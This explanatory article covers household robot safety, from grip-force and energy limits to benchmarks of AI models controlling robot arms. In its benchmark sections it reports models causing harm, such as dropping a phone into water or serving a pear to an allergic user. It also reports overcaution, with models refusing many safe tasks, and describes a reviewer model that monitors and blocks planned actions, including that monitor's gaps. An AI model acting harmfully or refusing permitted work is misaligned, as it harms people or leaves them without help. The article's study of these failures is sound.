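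Even the better version has to guess at properties that aren't visible. Shang and colleagues point out that a full and an empty opaque bottle can look identical but need very different forces. The method also estimates only the force needed to lift an object, not the force that would break it. An egg can withstand much more force than is needed to lift it. But the force that keeps a full paper cup from slipping may be enough to crush its sides, so the robot has to hold it differently, for example from below.

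Dropping an object is hardly safer for it than squeezing it. An egg that falls half a metre hits the floor with the 0.3 joules that the robot used to lift it. An energy tank can cause such a drop if it runs out during the lift and the software switches off the gripper along with the arm. Whether the robot should squeeze or drop an object therefore depends on what the object is and what is underneath. Dropping a can of paint spills the paint, which is worse than the dent a mild squeeze may leave.

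### Adjusting the grip

The robot can avoid much of this guesswork by starting with a gentle grip and tightening it only when the object begins to slip. In the tests by Shang and colleagues, a slip detector prevented a drop in every grasp that started with too little force. This favors a low initial force, as long as the detector reacts before the object falls. Their sensors took up to a tenth of a second to detect slip. A freely falling object drops 5 centimetres in that time, but most objects slide more slowly at first because the fingers still brake them.

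A robot can also estimate force without a force sensor. In *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated it from camera images of flexible fingers bending. In three test recordings, the estimate was wrong by 0.91 newtons on average, compared with 4.2 newtons for an estimate from the motor current. An error of 0.91 newtons would be small enough for handling an egg but too large for the paper cup.

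They used these estimates to label demonstrations, then trained a policy that proposes actions together with the force each should produce. At every step, the policy generates 32 proposals, and the robot carries out the one whose predicted force is closest to a target from the demonstrations. When the robot used a single proposal instead, its failures included a crushed berry and a dented drinks can. Selecting among proposals makes such errors less likely but does not cap the force. If all 32 proposals would press too hard, the robot still carries out one of them, and it doesn't compare the predicted force with the force it then exerts.

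In Lee and Lim (2026), *VisForce*, the policy's camera images show the current force at each fingertip and the desired force, which someone has to choose. Its grip became firmer as the desired force increased. On a real robot hand, it grasped and lifted an egg in 70 per cent of trials and a tube of toothpaste in 80 per cent. This tests physical handling more directly than the simulated grips, but failing with an egg three times in ten is still too often for a kitchen.

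Force readings can help even when a model has correctly judged what to do. *ForceHarness* (2026) gave force readings to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose AI model that controlled a robot without retraining. In a task with locked doors, the model judged all 20 doors correctly with or without the readings, but without them it failed to complete some attempts. With the readings, the peak force exceeded 25 newtons in 7 of 140 attempts across all tasks, fewer than with any comparison method.

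Three of those seven peaks came from a preprogrammed grasp the robot made before the model took over. The model's commands in that task never produced more than 13 newtons. A force cap therefore has to cover every program that can close the gripper, including simple routines without learning.

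## A gentle robot that does the wrong thing

A robot can hold a plastic bowl with the right force and still put it down on a lit hob. The bowl melts and the kitchen may catch fire, even though the arm's force and energy readings were normal. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, use the term semantic safety for the common-sense rules that prevent such task-level harm. Examples include not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not serving peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. The researchers point out that such rules are hard to list exhaustively.

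### Two motions with the same record

Suppose the robot lowers the same bowl onto the same hob twice, once when the hob is cold and once when it is lit. It follows the same path at the same speed, so the force and velocity at its hand match at every moment, and so do the torques and angles of its joints. Every quantity that software can calculate from this record also matches, including the energy, the power, the peak force and the balance of an energy tank. If $r$ is the record and $T$ is a test that either passes or rejects it, then

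$$r_{\text{cold}} = r_{\text{lit}} \;\Rightarrow\; T(r_{\text{cold}}) = T(r_{\text{lit}})$$

The test must pass both motions or reject both. A stricter limit doesn't help, because a limit low enough to stop the robot from putting the bowl on the lit hob also stops it from putting the bowl on the cold one. Training a neural network on the record doesn't help either, because the network receives the same input for both motions.

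A hob and a worktop are in different places, so the robot's joint angles differ when it puts a plastic bowl on one or the other. An engineer can therefore prevent the mistake by marking the hob as a forbidden zone, but this requires a map of the kitchen and also stops the robot from putting a saucepan on the hob. The contact force may change slightly, but only once the bowl has begun to melt.

The missing information can be quite simple. A temperature sensor in the gripper would let the robot tell a lit hob from a cold one, as would a hob that signals when it is on. Neither would help a robot that is about to hand somebody a knife. Handing it to an adult and handing it to a tall child can produce the same record, so the robot has to recognise the person to tell the two cases apart.

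### Energy that the robot only releases

In many household accidents, the energy that does the damage never passes through the robot. Take a vase of 0.5 kilograms that stands near the edge of a shelf, 1.5 metres above the floor. If the coefficient of friction is 0.3, sliding it 5 centimetres takes

$$0.3 \times 0.5 \times 9.81 \times 0.05 \approx 0.07 \text{ joules}$$

If that is far enough for the vase to tip over the edge, its fall releases $0.5 \times 9.81 \times 1.5 \approx 7.4$ joules, a hundred times the energy of the push. This ratio is $h/(\mu d)$ for a height $h$, a friction coefficient $\mu$ and a sliding distance $d$, so it doesn't depend on the vase's mass.

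The push draws only 0.07 joules from the tank. Someone else supplied the rest of the energy by lifting the vase onto the shelf. A budget below 0.07 joules would prevent the push, but it would also prevent the robot from lifting the vase more than 1.5 centimetres. It would be too small even for ordinary movement, since the 4-kilogram arm from the earlier examples has 0.125 joules of kinetic energy at a quarter of a metre per second. The arm could push the vase off the shelf just by coasting into it.

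Makers of slow, light robots sometimes argue that the robots are safe because they have little energy. Brad Porter, the chief executive of Cobot, whose wheeled robots can push carts in hospitals, said in a 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, "We don't need to impart a lot of energy into this space". This is a good argument about a robot bumping into someone, but it leaves out the energy the cart can gain. If a 100-kilogram cart rolls with a resistance of 20 newtons, pushing it half a metre to the top of a ramp takes 10 joules. If the ramp descends by one metre, gravity then supplies 981 joules.

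The table gives rough figures for other household tasks.

| What the robot does | Work by the robot | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Turns a gas tap by a quarter turn against 0.2 newton metres | 0.3 J | A 2-kilowatt burner releases 2,000 J every second, or unlit gas fills the room |
| Knocks over a full cup of coffee | 0.04 J | 250 grams of coffee give off about 52,000 J of heat in cooling from 85 to 35 °C |
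| Lifts a one-kilogram bottle of bleach by 10 centimetres and pours it into an acidic cleaner | 1 J | The mixture gives off chlorine gas |
| Lifts a half-gram pill by 50 centimetres and gives it to a child | 0.0025 J | The pill may poison the child |

The harm from the bleach and the pill doesn't depend on mechanical energy. The pill is also harmless, or even necessary, for the person it belongs to. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) includes a hospital case in which a three-year-old had taken a pill from his grandmother's pill case.

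A robot can also do harm by failing to act. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot chef that leaves the kitchen while the stove is on. The robot does no mechanical work on the stove, so limiting its energy would not prevent this kind of harm.

An engineer could extend the energy account to include energy the robot is about to release, and debit 7.4 joules for pushing the vase. That would be an improvement, but the software would need to know the vase's mass and the shelf's height, and to predict that the vase will fall. The hard part would then be understanding the scene, and no figure in joules would make sense for the pill even then.

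### Judging a scene

General-purpose AI models increasingly choose what a robot does, either directly or by instructing a policy that controls the motors. Many safety tests for these models consist only of questions about a scene, and answering those is easier than acting safely in it.

Jindal and colleagues at Google DeepMind built ASIMOV-2.0, a set of such questions based on hospital injury reports and the physical limits of robots. The three leading models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) correctly named the most likely injury from written descriptions in 92.3 per cent of cases on average. They were worse at predicting the effect of an action. The best score was 74 per cent for whether an action would raise or lower the risk, and 66 per cent for how severe the likely injury would be afterwards. A robot has to choose what to do, so it needs these predictions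 more than the name of the injury.

The models also did worse with videos than with text. When Jindal and colleagues asked for the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury, Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average, which is longer than the 0.55 seconds a vase takes to fall from a shelf 1.5 metres high.

A newer test, *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), gave sixteen models 1,632 tasks with computer-generated images of robots at work. For a single image, the model had to choose between going ahead, going ahead with precautions, asking a question and refusing. For a sequence of images, it could also try to recover from a failure or call a person. It then had to explain the risk and propose a suitable next step. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, but got everything right in only 56.1 per cent of the single-image tasks and 61.5 per cent of the sequences. GPT-6 Astra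 reached 55.8 and 57.2 per cent.

The models would cause harm less often than these low scores suggest, because the scores also count holding back from a safe task as a mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 never told the robot to go ahead with a task that it should have refused. It skipped a necessary precaution, question, refusal or call for help in 4.6 per cent of the single-image tasks that needed one, but it held back in 49.2 per cent of the safe tasks, so many of its mistakes would only make the robot less useful. Training on safety examples can make a model hold back more often. A small model that Cui and colleagues trained on 40,000 examples stopped approving harmful tasks, but it held back in 71.9 per cent of safe sequences, up from 47.4 per cent.

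Researchers disagree about the models' main weakness. *IS-Bench* (2025), which tests models on simulated household tasks, identifies it as a failure to notice risks. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes another simulated test, with 1,350 hazardous tasks, in which many models noticed hazards but did not plan or act accordingly.

Cui and colleagues' results give the survey some support. In the single-image tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right type of response 72.6 per cent of the time. Requiring a correct explanation of the risk lowered its score by 3 percentage points, and requiring a suitable next step lowered it by another 13.5. When the model chose the right type of response, it therefore failed to work out what to do more often than it failed to identify the danger. But Cui and colleagues did not check the explanations when the type of response was wrong, so the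 model may also have overlooked hazards in some of those cases.

### Acting in a scene

*SafeAgentBench* (2024) tested language models that plan tasks in a simulated home. Even the best ones struggled to reject hazardous tasks, and switching to a better language model improved planning but hardly improved safety awareness. Newer models differ much more from each other, and some of the evidence now comes from tests on a physical robot arm.

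*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six general-purpose models controlling robot arms on 92 simulated tasks, run three times each, and 13 tasks on a real arm, run once each. Some tasks were harmful from the start, and others had a hazard along the way or one that appeared during the movement. Near misses, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, counted as harm. A model could succeed safely by completing the task or, where appropriate, by refusing in time.

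| Model | Harm in simulation | Harm on the real arm | Safe success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 2 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 2 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 5 of 13 | 6 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 3 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 10 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | Not tested | Not tested |

Each model had only 13 runs on the real arm, which is too few to rank models that are one or two runs apart. The results do show that a model can judge tasks well and still act badly. Claude Opus 5.5 never approved a harmful task in the image tests, but it dropped a phone into a bowl of water when it controlled the arm. The instruction in this type of task is to put the item on the left into the water on the right, which would be fine if the item were a sponge. The image and arm tests used different tasks, so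 they don't show how much worse the model is at acting than at judging.

The models were particularly poor at tasks where the goal was harmless but the obvious way of reaching it was not. GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk directly over a power strip on the way to a basket. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models rarely plan for safety unless someone gives them explicit rules. Memory failures were rare, but Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on the plate of a user who had mentioned a pear allergy in the previous round.

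When people were close to the real arm, the four better models became very cautious. None of them managed to move a cleaver around a hand or pass a small knife to a person, although GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined such tasks in simulation. A robot can also avoid harm by doing very little. The Dream API, a commercial robot-control service, caused no harm in 39 simulated runs on a smaller set of tasks, but only 28.2 per cent of those runs were safe successes. After a user mentioned a peanut allergy, it would not put down a plate.

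Google DeepMind has also moved from testing models with questions towards testing their actions. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a test of models that direct a robot's motor policy. It measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when unsure. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that their model stops a humanoid when a person is near and resumes once the area is clear. This is the company's account of its own product. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Stopping for people also would not prevent harm when nobody is near, such as from a bowl on a hob in an empty kitchen.

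Timing is difficult even when a model understands the task. Hansen and Xu tested how precisely their model can find a key moment in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its average error was 0.96 seconds. At a pouring rate of 50 millilitres per second, stopping that late would pour 48 millilitres too much.

### Turning hazards into regions to avoid

Some hazards depend on the path the robot takes, and software can steer it around them. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) introduced a filter that does this. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how the filter works. Image-recognition software first labels the objects in the scene. A language model then uses the labels to identify dangerous combinations, such as a cup of water above a laptop. The software turns each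 combination into a region, and a control barrier function keeps the robot out of it.

A control barrier function limits how fast the robot may approach the region. In a simple version, $h$ is the distance to the region, $\alpha$ is a constant that the engineer chooses, and the filter makes the smallest change to the commanded velocity that satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

With $\alpha$ set to 2 per second, the cup may approach the space above the laptop at 20 centimetres per second from 10 centimetres away, but at only 2 centimetres per second from 1 centimetre away. If the robot follows these commands accurately, the cup never enters that space. The guarantee covers only the regions that the language model has identified, and the language model works only with labels such as "hob", which is the same whether the hob is hot or cold.

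Sosa Guzmán and colleagues therefore give a model both the image itself and the instruction. The model first decides whether to reject the task, because some tasks, such as putting a metal cup in a microwave, are dangerous whatever path the robot takes. If the model accepts the task, it lists pairs of objects and a spatial relation to avoid for each pair. For example, the cup must not be above the laptop.

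The software finds the laptop in the image, uses a depth camera to locate its surface and extends that surface upwards into a column of points. It then smooths the points into a density $\rho$ and calculates

$$\Gamma = 1 + \frac{\ln(\rho_{\text{ref}}/\rho)}{\kappa}$$

where $\rho_{\text{ref}}$ is the density at the edge of the column and $\kappa$ sets how far its influence reaches. $\Gamma$ is 1 at the edge, higher outside and lower inside. The software calculates it for the corners, face centres and middle of a box around the cup and uses the lowest value, because part of the cup can enter the column before the hand does. A motion controller then steers the cup around the column.

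The results depend heavily on the choice of model. With an ordinary written prompt, GPT-4o rejected 79.8 per cent of acceptable tasks and missed 25 per cent of the hazards. When it had to answer by choosing from a fixed set of safety functions, it rejected no acceptable tasks and missed 7.5 per cent of the hazards. But four of the seven models missed more hazards with the fixed functions than without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 0.7 per cent without them and 23.6 per cent with them. GPT-6 missed only 3.8 per cent with the functions, but cost more than four times as much as GPT-4o.

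The method also takes its image before the robot starts to move. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, the robot is lifting a dumbbell to put in a laundry basket when a cat jumps into the basket. A filter that relies on the first image would have no region for the cat.

### Written rules and checks before each action

Another remedy is to give the model written rules, which Sermanet and colleagues call a constitution. They generated rules automatically from hospital injury reports and from images edited to add dangers. They then had software revise the rules to handle difficult cases. For one constitution, this raised agreement with human judgements from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent. The best constitution reached 84.3 per cent.

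At that rate, the model still disagrees with people in about one case in six. Many of the questions concern borderline situations, so it may disagree less often in ordinary housework. An owner can read the rules and change them, for instance to add a child's allergy. However, this result comes from questions about scenes, and a robot whose model answers correctly may still break the rules when it acts.

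LEASH, a safety layer by Zhu and colleagues, gives the same written rules to the model that plans the robot's task and to a separate, faster model that reviews the planner's decisions using current camera images. The reviewing model gives each proposal a safety score, and the software blocks the proposal unless the score is above a threshold. LEASH checks the task at the start and every action before it begins. During longer actions, it also checks just before the robot opens the gripper or pours something.

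In simulation, this reduced the number of harmful runs from 31 to 0 out of 276 for GPT-6 Astra, but only from 25 to 16 for Gemini 4 Argon, which seemed to ignore the rules in some runs. On the real arm, four models caused no harm, while Grok 4.7 still caused harm in 5 of 13 runs. The checks added less than 2 per cent to the time that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol took in simulation.

This is the best evidence so far that such checks prevent task-level harm, especially in simulation. On the real arm, a model that causes harm in one run out of five would have about a 5 per cent chance of causing none in 13 runs. Each of the four models succeeded safely in 11 of the 13 tasks. The other two tasks involved the cleaver and the small knife, so the checks did not solve the problem of working with sharp tools near people.

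IS-Bench found that reasoning about safety lowered task success, while Zhu and colleagues found that the rate of safe success rose for every model. But the measures differ, because Zhu and colleagues count a proper refusal as a success.

During a long action, the reviewing model checks only the opening of the gripper and pouring. Neither check applies if the back of the robot's hand pushes a vase off the shelf while the robot is reaching for a book. To prevent this, the model would have to predict the accident before the reach begins.

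### Forbidding the task

A manufacturer can also forbid certain tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), which sets out the model's intended use, tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work. It names healthcare, transportation and other areas where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage, which, taken literally, would include most cooking.

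Such a term is an instruction to the user and does not stop the robot from doing what it forbids. A home robot could follow a ban on hot, heavy or sharp items only if it could recognise them. Jindal and colleagues tested a similar ability by giving models a robot's limits, such as a maximum load of 20 kilograms, and asking them to point to suitable objects in an image. The models broke the stated limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. They were models from 2025, however, and the limits also covered the shape of the gripper, which the models handled especially badly.

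Parts of a ban on handling hot, heavy or sharp objects are easier to enforce with hardware. A load sensor in the wrist can detect a heavy object as the robot starts to lift it, a temperature sensor can detect a hot one, and a locked drawer can keep knives out of reach. The ban then works even when the model is wrong about the object, but the robot can no longer help with dinner. The ban also misses many dangerous cases, because objects like the vase and the pill are not hot, heavy or sharp.

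### Budgets set by a supervisor

Engineers who favour energy-based control can reply that a robot's energy budget doesn't have to be the same for every task. In the framework that Califano and colleagues describe, a supervisor, a higher-level part of the control software, supplies energy to the tank according to the task. It can supply a few joules for lifting a pan, much less for wiping a glass, and none for a task it rejects.

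The energy tank is therefore useful for enforcing the supervisor's decisions. Every movement that requires work from the arm draws on the tank, so a policy cannot carry out a rejected lift by finding an unusual way to command the motors. But the supervisor has to detect that the hob is lit and reject the task before it supplies the energy, because enough energy to put the bowl on a cold hob is also enough to put it on a lit one. The tank also cannot prevent harm that requires no work from the arm. A robot already holding a phone over a bowl of water can drop it in by opening its gripper, which usually has a separate motor.

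A task budget can detect some mistakes by itself. Suppose the supervisor provides 0.5 joules for lifting an empty 100-gram cup by 30 centimetres, which takes 0.3 joules. If the cup actually contains 250 grams of coffee, the lift takes about 1 joule and the tank runs out halfway. The budget detects this mistake because the coffee changes the record of force and movement. It would not detect a lit hob, which leaves that record unchanged.

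Stopping halfway can also be dangerous, because a robot that freezes with a tilted kettle keeps pouring. The supervisor needs a safe way to end each task, such as tilting the kettle back and setting it down, and enough energy in reserve to carry it out. Califano and colleagues acknowledge that engineers generally have to work out these energy budgets case by case, and that this gets harder as tasks become more complex.

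The reply is stronger for a policy that moves badly. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, part of the harm from GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 came from unstable motion rather than poor judgement. Both models struck the tabletop with the real arm, Grok 4.7 also hit a camera, and GPT-6 Luna collided with people in simulation. An energy budget would have limited such blows, because it does not depend on understanding the scene. It can also limit a lasting push if the engineer sets a maximum stiffness for the virtual spring and compensates for the load, and if the contact surfaces are blunt. A model that puts a bowl on a lit hob may also swing its arm into someone, and the budget would help limit the harm from the swing.

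### What each layer has to know

A home robot would need several of these protections together, and each depends on different information.

| Layer | What it has to know | A mistake it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and force limits | Speed, stiffness, load, contact area and how long the contact lasts | Swinging the arm into someone |
| Motion filter | Where the objects are, their shapes and which combinations are dangerous | Carrying coffee over a laptop |
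| Check before each action | Whether things are hot, full or switched on, who is nearby and what they said earlier | Putting a bowl on a lit hob |
| Check of the whole task | What the instruction would lead to in this particular room | Putting a metal cup in a microwave |
| Supervisor's budget | How much energy the approved task normally takes and how to end it safely | Lifting a full cup that should be empty |

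The layers also work at very different speeds. Software can update an energy tank hundreds of times a second. A general-purpose model is much slower. When Zhu and colleagues tried GPT-6 Luna as the reviewer, each safety check took about 20 seconds. Their faster reviewing models avoid most of this delay, but even a fast check is too late once a vase has begun to fall, so a check that depends on understanding the scene has to come before the robot moves.

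Adding safety layers helps less if they all depend on the same judgement. A glass-topped electric hob can look cold but still be hot for several minutes after someone switches it off. If the planning model, motion filter and supervisor rely on the same camera image, all three may treat the hob as safe. A temperature sensor in the gripper would still detect the heat.
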